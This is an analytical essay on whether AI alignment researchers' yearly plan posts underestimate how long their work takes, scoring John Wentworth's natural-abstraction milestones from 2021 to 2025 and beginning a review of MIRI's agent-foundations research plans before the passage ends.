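# Do alignment researchers' yearly plans underestimate how long the work takes?

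## What the plan posts are and how their time estimates can be scored

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems, including ones far more capable than today's, do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common one that covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Scientists largely do not know what goals or values current systems have, if any, so much research uses the shorter definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Researchers also disagree about what needs aligning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception in which an aligned system is one that reliably carries out its users' tasks, which makes improving alignment much the same as improving performance.

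Some alignment researchers, working alone or in small groups, publish a plan post every year or so. They explain what they intend to work on and why, sometimes with dates, and often review how the previous plan went.

Alignment researchers have practical reasons for publishing their plans. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote *The Plan* in December 2021 to explain the reasoning behind his priorities. The post is a dialogue with a sceptic who keeps telling him that he sounds too optimistic. Steven Byrnes works on how to align a future AI whose learning algorithm resembles the brain's. He ends *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025 and plan for 2026, by asking anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to make the case. He has reason to ask, because by his account practically everyone in the field believes that many of the others' projects would do harm if they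 succeeded. Rob Bensinger, writing on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment because he also wanted plans that outsiders can criticise. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but still wanted Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs.

### Four terms

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks ran late. The psychologist Roger Buehler, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives the example of a student who has finished every past assignment just before the deadline but insists that the next one will be done well ahead of it. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named scientists and writers as notorious cases in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977).

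Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is partly about probability. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather stays good. Each disturbance is unlikely, so the planner ignores it, but the chance that at least one will occur may be large. With ten independent disturbances, each with a 10% chance, it is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). They argue that adding a margin for delays seldom fixes the estimate, because the new figure stays too close to the old one.

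Taking the inside view means estimating from the details of the project itself, while taking the outside view means estimating from how long similar projects took. Kahneman learned the difference in the 1970s while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making, as he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*. After about a year of work, he had each member write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert already knew this when giving an estimate in line with everyone else's. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the close match with the other teams' times a fluke and bases his case for the outside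 view on more general grounds.

The outside view requires a set of comparable projects, which hardly exists for some questions. Kahneman and Tversky mention predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia. They suggest that when past projects look too different to compare, it sometimes helps to compare percentage cost overruns instead of absolute costs, because two technically different development projects may still have exceeded their budgets by similar percentages. Future planners could similarly use records of how late earlier alignment milestones were reached.

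"Preparadigmatic" describes a field whose researchers do not yet agree on its main questions, methods and standards of success. The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that an immature science consists of competing schools with different procedures and theories, and that even a single school advances slowly because it spends so much effort arguing over fundamentals. In Wentworth's examples, engineers who put a satellite into orbit know what the subproblems are and which approximations are safe, while researchers who study agency, meaning what it is for a system to have goals and pursue them, cannot settle whether a bacterium is an agent.

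Estimates are calibrated when they come true as often as their author said they would. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside those ranges 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did far better when they predicted the next day's temperature. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and quick feedback, but a researcher with a yearly plan gets little of either.

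### Which statements are time estimates

Plan posts mix four kinds of statement, and *The Plan* has all of them. Its nearest milestone, a result that Wentworth says he will reach, is about abstraction. He wanted algorithms that could find high-level concepts such as "tree" inside a simulated environment or a trained neural network.

| Kind of statement | Wentworth's version in 2021 | Time estimate? |
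|---|---|---|
| What I will work on | After abstraction, why trained and evolved systems are so modular | No |
| When I will finish a given result | Efficient abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022 | Yes |
| How long the whole agenda will take | Better than even odds that the plan works before advanced AI arrives | Yes |
| When the field will change | From roughly preparadigmatic to roughly paradigmatic in about five years | Yes |

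A statement about what someone will work on may turn out false, but it can't show that the work took longer than expected, because it doesn't say when anything will be finished. Byrnes's plan for 2026 is an example. He means to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AI, or make progress towards solving it, or else to prove, or make progress towards proving, that no solution exists. That is a sensible way to describe open-ended research, but nearly any productive year would satisfy it.

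The estimate for the whole agenda depends on a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because "in time" meant before AGI, which is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Wentworth's median for its arrival was 10 to 15 years, or between 2031 and 2036. Such forecasts matter here only as deadlines, because they concern what AI developers will build. A researcher can be badly wrong about that and still judge his own pace well, or the reverse.

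In *The Plan*, Wentworth also wrote that if AGI suddenly seemed close, he would need 18 to 24 months to put together the best alignment scheme that current understanding allowed. He expected to need less than 12 months, and had added the rest for the planning fallacy, safety margins and some time to iterate. Kahneman and Tversky distrusted this kind of slippage margin, though his is unusually generous. The 18 to 24 months start only when he decides that time is short, so until then nobody can say whether the margin is large enough.

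The count excludes company roadmaps with public deadlines. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the dates by which leaders of the large AI companies expect to fully automate AI research, the earliest being mid-2027, but these dates are for a capability and are weak evidence of how long alignment work takes. Even when a company commits to an alignment goal, a reorganisation can end the effort regardless of the state of the research. Arb Research found no named successor to OpenAI's former Superalignment team.

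### The scoring rule

Each estimate needs four entries: the author's wording, the probability if there is one, the due date and the outcome. The due date runs from the post that gave the estimate, so "about five years" in a post of December 2021 means December 2026. Where the author gives a range, the later end counts. The estimate then gets one of five marks:

- met, if the result existed by the due date;
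- late, if the date passed without the result, or a later post moved the date back (either is slippage);
- dropped, if later posts abandon the milestone, replace it or stop mentioning it;
- not yet due;
- too vague to score, if the author gave no date, or no way to tell whether the thing had happened.

If an author misses a milestone's date and then abandons the work, the milestone counts as dropped. The share of estimates met is the number met divided by the total number met, late and dropped.

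The wording affects the score because authors hedge. Wentworth used the phrase "actually expect/hope" about the algorithms for early 2022, and an expectation is much stronger than a hope. For the five-year change in the field, he added the fallback that he would at least have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anyone else adopted it. The prediction and the fallback could easily be scored differently. Few authors attach a probability to a date. Without one, "I expect to finish by June" is most naturally read as a median, a date as likely to be missed as met, but that is a guess about what the author meant.

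Suppose a researcher lists ten results in January, gives a median date within the year for each, and misses the first date. That miss is almost no evidence of bad judgement, because a perfectly calibrated researcher misses half of all median dates. A researcher who meets only one in ten median dates would miss the first with a probability of 90%, against 50% for the calibrated researcher, so a single miss barely distinguishes the two.

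By December the same researcher has finished three results on time and a fourth some months late. The other six belonged to an approach that no longer looked promising, and the year-end review leaves them out. Someone reading the review sees that three of four milestones were on time and concludes that the researcher is, if anything, too cautious. Counting the dropped milestones, only three of ten were finished on time. That looks like overconfidence, but it is still weak evidence, because a calibrated researcher would do that badly or worse about 17% of the time if the ten outcomes were independent. Kahneman's curriculum teams are a real example of the same problem. Anyone who asked only about the finished textbooks would have heard that they took "seven to ten years", but not that two teams in five produced nothing.

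One objection to counting dropped milestones against researchers is that abandoning weak ideas is part of their job, and some never meant the plan as a commitment. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth says that he is not really trying to make the plan happen. He regards plans as possible routes and works on problems that block many of them, in the hope that the work will still be useful when events take a route nobody foresaw. Byrnes gives an example of a good reason to stop. He had intended to write in 2025 about scenarios with many competing AGIs, but ended up with notes and "much lingering confusion". Meanwhile, he became more convinced that a single AGI would dominate, which made the question look moot, so he openly dropped it.

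As the objection says, dropping a milestone doesn't mean a researcher did anything wrong. The estimate still counts as missed, because a funder or colleague who had relied on the date would have ended up without the result, whatever the reason. A forecast of research time has to allow for changes of direction, just as a builder's has to allow for strikes. Marking dropped milestones separately keeps abandoned ideas from being mistaken for slow work.

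### The five cases and what they leave out

The five cases are Wentworth's posts from 2021 to 2025; MIRI's research plans from 2014 to 2020; Byrnes's yearly reviews; the mathematical agendas of the Alignment Research Center and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, counted as one case; and the plan of Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Each has a public plan, at least one later review and an agenda meant to run for several years. Without a review, there would often be no outcome to record, and projects of a few weeks provide little evidence of how well people estimate the time needed for long research.

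These conditions bias the sample in more than one direction. They exclude researchers who announced a plan and then stopped posting, whose milestones probably fared worse than average. They also exclude short projects, which may well have run closer to schedule. Private plans are unavailable. Arb Research also relied on public information alone when it surveyed a year of alignment papers and forum posts, and it concedes that its survey mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about.

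The sample also heavily overrepresents theory. Much of the field now works on adjusting the behaviour of existing models. Arb Research estimates that this work occupies more than 500 full-time equivalents, mostly in company teams, where an engineer can often run an experiment and see within days whether it worked. Most of the five cases concern slower work by a few people who read each other's work and argue with one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

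## John Wentworth's "The Plan", 2021 to 2025

John Wentworth published *The Plan* on 10 December 2021 and has reviewed it every December since, most recently on 31 December 2025. By 2023 he was working with another researcher, David Lorell. The five posts contain nine estimates worth scoring, four of which now have an outcome. None of the four came true on time. That record is less bad than it sounds, partly because Wentworth thought one of the four would probably fail.

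### What the plan is

The plan rests on what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. His usual example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time even a superintelligent observer could predict little about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, number of molecules and volume. Any mind that wants to predict the gas will therefore end up using those three numbers. According to the hypothesis, most of the physical world is like this, in that a short summary of a system contains nearly everything about it that matters at a distance. Everyday concepts such as "tree" and "car" would be summaries of this kind, and many sorts of mind, including neural networks, would learn roughly the same ones.

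If that is true, an AI will have its own version of the concepts people care about, and researchers could look for it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth says he would first learn to translate reliably between an AI's internal concepts and human ones. Then he would search the AI's concepts for one that would make a good goal and replace the AI's current goal with it. He calls this "retargeting the search". It requires the AI to contain a general-purpose search process whose goal someone can swap. If advanced AIs don't have one, he thinks the theory would still make it far easier to see what they are representing.

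Since late 2023 his main mathematical tool has been the natural latent. Divide a system into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be some summary of the whole. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- given Λ, the parts tell you nothing more about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ);
- you can work out Λ from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in either half of the box, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules on the right by studying those on the left.

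These conditions explain why different minds should agree. Suppose a person summarises the system with Λ, an AI summarises it with Λ′, and both summaries are natural latents. You can work out Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. If Λ did not determine Λ′, knowing X₁ would still help you predict X₂ after you knew Λ, which the first condition rules out. So Λ determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ. In real systems the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth's earlier mathematics did not work well with approximations, and he writes in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) that natural latents basically solved that problem.

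The theory then has to succeed on real systems. Wentworth calls the work of getting it to that point the "theory-practice gap", and in 2021 he expected it to take most of the effort. He also expected it to be very hard only the first few times. He compared it to the transistor, where engineers developed other solid-state devices much more easily once the first field-effect transistor worked.

### The nine estimates

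| Estimate | Made | Due | Outcome by October 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | December 2021 | June 2022 | "Basically didn't happen" | Late |
| Field becomes roughly paradigmatic in about 5 years | December 2021 | December 2026 | He largely gave up this hope in 2024 | Dropped |
| At the least, a workable paradigm of his own | December 2021 | December 2026 | Still looking for the "next foothold" in December 2025 | Not yet due |
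| Better than even odds that the plan works before AGI | December 2021 | 2036 | He cut the odds to below 50% in 2024 | Not yet due |
| Emergency scheme in 18 to 24 months | December 2021 | 24 months after he decides that time is short | He has not started the clock | Not yet due |
| Core concepts of agency in about 3 years | December 2021, made public a year later | December 2024 | First core piece in place by December 2025 | Late |
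| Whole plan in about 8 years | December 2021, made public a year later | December 2029 | He has not repeated the figure since 2022 | Not yet due |
| 40% chance that the field converges on decoding neural networks in 1 to 2 years | December 2022 | December 2024 | Did not happen | Late |
| A simple product, if experiments with image models succeed | December 2023 | None | A first attempt failed in early 2024 | Too vague to score |

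### The abstraction algorithms

The history of the first estimate in the table begins before *The Plan*. In April 2021 Wentworth introduced a project called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He wanted eventually to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool that could be pointed at any environment and give a standard description of the natural concepts in it. The first step was to find practical algorithms for computing the abstractions in a simulated environment, because the brute-force calculations are hopelessly large. He planned to spend at least six months on the project.

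Wentworth already had code that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. He hoped to extend it by treating more complicated systems as roughly linear within small regions. That September, in an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this approach had hit "a brick wall" sooner than he expected. The obstacle was chaos. A chaotic system moves far from its starting point and eventually returns close to it, so looking only at a small region doesn't show which information chaos will destroy. He had to go back to theory, which he described as glacially slow.

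He did get a result he was excited about, the Telephone Theorem. As information passes outward through successive layers of a system, each layer can preserve or lose it but can't add to it. In the long run the system either conserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely, and it conserves only what is carried by quantities that are exactly equal in the distant parts. Wentworth had found the key condition early on but abandoned it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later he arrived at it again while thinking about a different diagram, which would have been hard to schedule.

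By September 2021 Wentworth had spent six months on the problem, his first approach had failed, and progress had been much slower than he wanted. He still felt "very close to the first big milestone", a program that takes in a low-level simulation and outputs its natural abstractions. In December he put that milestone in the first half of 2022. He expected engineers to then apply the algorithms to neural networks while he worked on other things.

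A year later he reported that it basically hadn't happened. He and another researcher had each tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that produces complicated patterns from simple rules, and had basically failed. A narrower experiment on a small image-generating network had gone well. He said he had spent most of his time on other things. He had accepted nearly every conference or workshop invitation in the first half of the year, trained new researchers, and written up introductory arguments that nobody else had.

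Those interruptions probably don't explain the miss. In the same review, Wentworth wrote that running a computational experiment and exploring its results takes him a couple of weeks at most, and that he was once again waiting on theory. His next step was to work out the algorithms that a new proof implied, and then implement them. The algorithms he had hoped to be demonstrating by June had still not been worked out in December, and a few more free weeks in the spring would hardly have changed that.

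His overall verdict on 2022 was that theory had gone considerably faster than expected and crossing the theory-practice gap mildly slower, yet the only theoretical result with a target date was late. His sense that theory was going well came from results he hadn't planned, and from finding that other questions about agency became much easier once he had a workable definition of abstraction. He noted that fast theory combined with slow practice can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. In March 2023, *Natural Abstractions*, a long review by three other researchers, gave formal proofs of several of his results, including the Telephone Theorem, and criticised the agenda's progress to date.

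The milestone counts as late, because Wentworth reported the miss and never abandoned the aim. But its place in the plan changed. In 2021, Wentworth expected the measuring tool to start a period of rapid progress. By the 2023 version, he expected a future "grand theorem" to make much the same tool possible. The theorem would show that systems under selection pressure, such as evolving animals and neural networks in training, come to mirror the natural abstractions around them. Wentworth gave no date for the theorem.

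### Three years for the concepts, eight for the whole plan

In December 2022, Wentworth first disclosed that when he wrote *The Plan* he had privately expected the work to take about 8 years. He had allowed 3 years to settle the core concepts of agent foundations (the theory of agency) and 5 to cross the gap between theory and practice. He thought the first year's progress had matched this pace or slightly exceeded it, so the estimate was "now down to 7". Because he reported the original estimate from memory a year later, it is weaker evidence than a date published in advance. But it is his only estimate for the whole job that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

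The eight years end in December 2029. The three years for concepts ended in December 2024, or at the latest in December 2025, counting from the post where Wentworth disclosed them. He expected the two kinds of work to overlap, with most of the theory in the earlier years, so some theory could have been unfinished at the end of 2024 without contradicting his forecast.

Much of the work remained unfinished. By 2024, Wentworth and Lorell had natural latents and had applied them to the meaning of words. They also had a model of an agent that resolved Wentworth's most pressing confusions about what kind of thing human values are. But a year later, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes natural latents as only the first core mathematical piece of a future theory, though arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone has on the core problem. It also lists questions that the existing theory doesn't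 answer. The theory can identify which variables should appear in a system's high-level laws, such as the gas laws, but is little help in working out the laws themselves. It also explains much more about what information a good description has to pass around than about how to represent that information.

All of this work belongs to what they call the territory-first prong, the study of which abstractions the physical world makes natural. They understand less about the mind-first prong, the study of how those abstractions end up inside a trained network. They have some candidate tools for it, but none addresses the central question. If the first core piece took four years, the estimate of three years to settle the core concepts was too short. No post records this, because none after 2022 mentions the three-year or eight-year figures.

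### A paradigm within five years

Wentworth called the shift to a paradigm a "crucial load-bearing part" of his reasons for optimism. He expected that in about five years the field would go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools, and that progress would then speed up. He based this estimate on his impression of the rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close existing ideas were to what the field needed.

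In his first review, in December 2022, Wentworth thought the general shape of the paradigm had become visible. By his account, he, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had all arrived at roughly the same problem by early that year. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, were approaching it experimentally. He therefore gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Some of this evidence was hard for others to check. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth answered that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the topic yet and that they had talked about it in person.

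Two years later he had "largely given up" on the hope of a field-wide paradigm. He and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves and rely on fewer people for narrower projects. He therefore lowered his probability of a good outcome to definitely below 50%. He did this openly and explained why, so the estimate counts as dropped about two years before its due date.

Wentworth's forecast was about the whole field, so it could fairly be tested against the state of the field in December 2026, even though he has dropped it. The evidence so far suggests that the result would be the same. Researchers still disagree about what alignment means. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of research agendas, estimates that 1 to 10 full-time equivalents work on Wentworth's approach, while Arb Research estimates more than 500 for work on adjusting the behaviour of existing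 models. There is some convergence, as the entry's recent outputs include the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways, which came from researchers outside Wentworth's circle. But several groups can find an idea interesting without being close to a shared roadmap.

The discussion under the 2024 update shows that interpretability still lacks a paradigm, since even sympathetic researchers disagree about what kind of system to study first. Wentworth thinks the field should focus on networks that generate images, because pixels have a simpler relationship to physical objects than words do, and he calls its focus on language models a mistake. Other interpretability researchers replied that images are messy, that text comes with much of the useful processing already done, and that lessons about how networks learn should carry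 over between the two anyway.

In December 2022, Wentworth gave a 40% chance that the field would converge by December 2024. It did not, so this report counts the forecast as late. But he had considered that outcome more likely than not, so the miss alone does not show that he was poorly calibrated.

His fallback prediction from 2021 was that he would at least have a workable paradigm himself by this December. In the latest post, he and Lorell describe their current work as "wide open, very exploratory" and write that they don't yet know what the next foothold will look like. They do have a clear list of problems, which a generous judge might call a roadmap, but it would be hard to call it a set of tools.

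### The image editor and the missing productivity

At the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had been experimenting for a couple of months with Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images from text. They said that if the experiments succeeded, they would probably turn the results into a simple product to learn from paying users whether the theory worked, but they gave no date for this.

The product was to be an image editor. Such editors already existed, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that users could edit pictures in ways that felt natural. They wanted to get from theory to practice as fast as possible by trying the easiest and crudest option at every step. They doubted it would be that easy, but expected to learn something useful even if the editor failed. After three to four months it didn't work very well, and they hadn't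 learned much either. Wentworth now considers the project "a pretty major mistake".

The result is disappointing, but they had not promised a finished editor by any date, so there is no time estimate to score. They did misjudge how much a failure would teach them. When a commenter reminded Wentworth of his successful image experiment from 2022, he answered that the two experiments had gone about equally well, but the standard had risen. In 2022 it was enough to move anything in the picture in any natural way, whereas in 2024 they wanted to move one person's head. He also wrote that the difficulty of crossing the gap since 2022 had been "pretty on-par" with what he expected. Both statements can be true, but together they imply that two years of theory had brought little visible gain on this kind of task.

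The 2024 update also contains the closest thing to a new estimate of the time remaining. Earlier that year, Wentworth and Lorell had worked out that they would need to be roughly 3 to 4 times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible, though not easy. He credited Lorell with already making him about three times as productive, so they needed roughly the same increase again. He hoped much of it would come from regular feedback from experiments.

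Wentworth didn't convert this figure into years, so the conversion here is an inference. If they need to work m times as fast to finish in the time available, the work would take m times that long at their existing pace.

| Time available from 2024 | Where the figure comes from | Time needed at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 years | His shorter scenario for AGI | 6 to 12 years |
| 5 to 6 years | What was left of the eight-year estimate | 15 to 24 years |
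| About 10 years | His longer scenario for AGI, which he thought likelier | 30 to 40 years |

The last row is the most natural reading, because "on track" in these posts means finishing before AGI. Even the middle row gives at least twice the 7 years Wentworth thought were left in December 2022. On either reading he had a rolling horizon, meaning that his estimate of the time remaining grew as the years passed, although he never described it that way.

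The arithmetic is crude because research doesn't proceed at a steady rate. A single good idea can replace years of effort, as the Telephone Theorem nearly did. Wentworth may also have meant that he needed the extra productivity to have good odds of success, not to finish by a particular date. Part of the shortfall is work he had expected the rest of the field to do, which two people had to take on after he gave up on a shared paradigm.

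This may also be why he could write, in the same post, that their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. He offers no written forecast from 2020 to compare them with, so this is an impression in hindsight. If it is right, he underestimated the size of the problem, or overestimated how much of it other people would solve, rather than overestimating his own speed. Either mistake can make a researcher miss every date even if he gets more done each year than he expected.

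### How much he allowed for the planning fallacy

Wentworth tried to correct for the planning fallacy. He described his estimate of eight years as an inside view and his better than even odds as an outside view that allowed for the fallacy and for the "inevitable negative surprises". His median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, so the work could have taken 1.25 to 1.9 times his eight-year estimate and still been finished by then. His emergency plan had a similar margin. It allowed 18 to 24 months, which is at least 1.5 to 2 times his gut estimate of under 12 months.

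Most planners include no such margin, but these margins look small next to the few well-documented overruns. Kahneman's textbook took 3.2 times as long as the longest guess on his team. An overrun of that size would turn Wentworth's 8 years into about 26. Wentworth's own productivity figure from 2024 suggests that he was short by about the same factor, though one textbook and one research agenda are too few to establish a pattern.

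Earlier work on the theory of agency offered a more direct comparison. The imaginary sceptic in *The Plan* points out that this work had gone slowly, especially at MIRI, and asks why Wentworth expects to go so much faster. Wentworth replies that MIRI had been asking not quite the right questions. Its researchers wanted to design an AI with provable guarantees, so they studied how one system of formal proofs could trust its successor. He wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets, and thought this more general theory would be easier to find because there are so many examples in nature to check it against.

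Wentworth's argument is serious, and he may be right about the questions. But as a way to estimate time, it has the weakness that Kahneman's story illustrates. Any planner can point to something that sets their project apart from the slow ones, and the difference usually matters less than they thought. Wentworth considered the outside view by looking at the nearest comparable project, but he argued that it didn't apply.

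There is no sign that Wentworth allowed extra time for delays when he estimated how long the abstraction algorithms would take, and this is the clearest case of the planning fallacy in the posts. He had just spent six months on this problem and had written that it went more slowly than he wanted. Three months later, he gave himself about six more months to finish. His cautious wording makes a wrong estimate less serious, but he seems to have chosen the date with little regard for how the previous six months had gone.

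Wentworth's emergency plan remains untested. He repeated it in the same words in 2023. At the end of 2024 he thought AI that could improve itself broadly without human help might be only two to three years away, if the excitement about OpenAI's new reasoning models was justified. That is very close to when he had said he would change strategy. But his best guess was that the excitement was overblown, and a year later he and Lorell still planned to keep working on foundational questions "until very late in the game".

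### Whether the dates moved or disappeared

Wentworth never set a new date for any of his milestones. When the algorithms were late, he explained what had happened and described the next step, but he didn't estimate when he would reach it. He withdrew the forecast of a paradigm without replacing it. The three-year and eight-year figures appeared only once. Someone searching the posts for revised deadlines would find none and might conclude that the plan was on schedule.

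Wentworth also gave fewer estimates over time. In 2021 he gave several, including a half-year date for the algorithms and odds for the whole plan, and in 2022 he added several more. In 2023 only the emergency figure remained. In 2024 he gave a productivity multiplier and lower odds, and in 2025 he gave no dates or odds. Goals that never had a date also dwindled. In 2021 he expected that, once he had dealt with abstraction, most of the remaining progress would come from "selection theorems", results about which features evolution and training reliably produce. Two years later he thought singular learning theory, which relates how a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions, offered a better picture. At the end of 2024 he mentioned a new project with an image-generating network, but the next review doesn't report how it went.

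Wentworth may have stopped giving estimates because he concluded that he couldn't estimate this kind of work, which would be a reasonable response to the first two years. Stopping also fits his view of plans as possible routes rather than commitments. Whatever his reason, he no longer makes these estimates, so it is almost impossible to tell whether his calibration has improved or worsened.

The four available outcomes are weak evidence of overconfidence. If we treat the 40% forecast as stated and the other three as medians, a calibrated forecaster would miss all four about 7.5% of the time (0.5³ × 0.6), assuming the forecasts were independent. They weren't, because the two forecasts about the field concern nearly the same event. The three-year forecast for concepts also came from an inside view that Wentworth expected to be too fast. If we leave out that forecast and count the two about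 the field as a single even bet, the chance of missing everything rises to 25%.

### The criticism of 2025

Under the 2025 update, one commenter told Wentworth that he didn't seem to be making much progress "relative to your stated beliefs of how close you are". As evidence of those beliefs, the commenter quoted the line about needing 3 to 4 times the productivity, which he took to be based on about ten years until AGI. He thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon had criticised in Aristotle's followers. In the commenter's view, natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular solid object and the general concept "tree". He suspected that the theory was too simple to be useful, but admitted that he hadn't followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024.

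A second commenter agreed and went further. It seemed to him that Wentworth and Lorell understood some extremely simple cases a bit better and believed they were about to find a definitive theory of concepts. He thought asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy. He estimated that perhaps 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts, though he could imagine being persuaded that the number was closer to 1,000. The first commenter strongly disagreed with a comparison on that scale and ranked Wentworth third among all the thinkers he knew on the philosophy of alignment, though lower on alignment research.

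The charge about pace is partly unfair. In the sentence the commenter quoted, Wentworth and Lorell admit to being behind by a factor of three or four, so they were not claiming to be close. Wentworth had also lowered his odds in the same post. But the quotation does raise the question of whether they can catch up, which the 2025 update leaves open. In 2024 the plan depended on a large gain in productivity, and Wentworth expected much of it to come from experimental feedback. A year later he and Lorell report no such gain and no working product to provide the feedback, and they have moved to a more exploratory stage of theory.

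Nobody in the thread answered the criticism about pace. The replies were about whether anyone could swap an AI's goal by editing its internals, and how Wentworth compares with Wittgenstein. Another reader asked how Wentworth's AGI forecasts had changed since the previous year, and nobody answered that either.

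## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research plans, 2014 to 2020

MIRI did most of the slow work on agency that Wentworth's imaginary sceptic complained about. It published its first research agenda in 2014 and reviewed its progress every year. For 2015 to 2018, its researchers scored their progress in each problem area from 1 to 5 and compared the score with the one they had expected. Six scores were lower than expected and four were higher, and the average was exactly what they had expected. The bigger project that MIRI began in 2017 had no public milestones, and MIRI's leaders gave up on it after nearly four years.

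### What the agent foundations work was for

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided the work into six problems:

- logical uncertainty: how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check;
- naturalized induction: how a system can learn about a world that contains the system itself;
- decision theory: how to work out what would follow from a choice that the system doesn't in fact make;
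- Vingean reflection: how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself, whose exact reasoning it can't predict;
- error tolerance: how to build a system that lets people correct its mistakes;
- value specification: how to tell or teach a system what people want.

MIRI worked on these problems to achieve what Soares calls "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Solving them would not tell anyone how to build a safe AI. His example of deconfusion in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) is infinity. At ten, he couldn't make sense of the idea that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and infinity also confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he understood the idea, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He hoped that future AI developers would inherit clear concepts of "optimization"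 and "alignment" in the same way.

Researchers can't easily predict when they will reach that kind of goal. Soares wrote that it's hard to predict which further ideas an insight will lead to, and that some confusions probably can't be resolved until others have been. If so, adding researchers speeds up the work less than it would if they could tackle all the problems at once.

### Logical induction

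MIRI's best result came from work on logical uncertainty. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) describes two requirements for the probabilities a good reasoner assigns to claims it hasn't yet proved. First, they should be consistent with known logical relationships. If a program can output a 3 or a 7 but not both, the probabilities of the two outputs should add up to at most 1. Second, they should reflect observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, the reasoner should guess that 8s and 3s are equally common, even though it can't prove it. By early 2016 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two approaches seemed incompatible.

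Later that year, Scott Garrabrant found a way to satisfy both at once, called logical induction. It treats a reasoner's probability for a claim as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. If shares in "the program outputs 3" and "the program outputs 7" each cost 70 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.40 and never pay out more than $1. If a share in "the next digit of π is 8" always costs 50 cents, a trader can sell one for every digit and pay out on only about a tenth of them. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This condition covers both requirements because violating either would eventually let some trader make such profits.

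Logical induction also helped with Vingean reflection. There had been no major advance on that problem since late 2012, so MIRI planned to give it less attention in 2016 and wait for better tools. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) explains that a logical inductor can hold reasonable beliefs about its own beliefs without running into paradoxes, which settled several outstanding questions about how a reasoner can trust itself.

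Soares had come close to giving a date for this kind of progress in 2015, during his first weeks as MIRI's director. In an online question session in October 2016, announced by Rob Bensinger, he recalled naming five open problems at a similar session the year before and saying he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He now thought logical induction was serious progress on two of them, perhaps three, and it had taken little more than a year.

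"Thrilled" expresses a hope, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but MIRI met the target well before the date. Soares's framing helped, because serious progress on any one of five problems is much easier to achieve than a specified result on one of them, such as Wentworth's abstraction algorithms. A researcher who can't tell which idea will work can still give a reasonable estimate if several different successes would count.

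### Expected and actual progress, 2015 to 2018

MIRI's yearly scores are the nearest thing to a calibration record in the cases covered here. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the scale:

- 1: limited progress;
- 2: weak-to-modest;
- 3: modest;
- 4: modest-to-strong;
- 5: sizable.

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) collects Soares and Garrabrant's scores. Soares made the forecasts for the first three years, and both judged the results. Each score reflects the year's most important result in a research area, so ten small results count for no more than one. In the tables, the expected score comes first and the actual score second.

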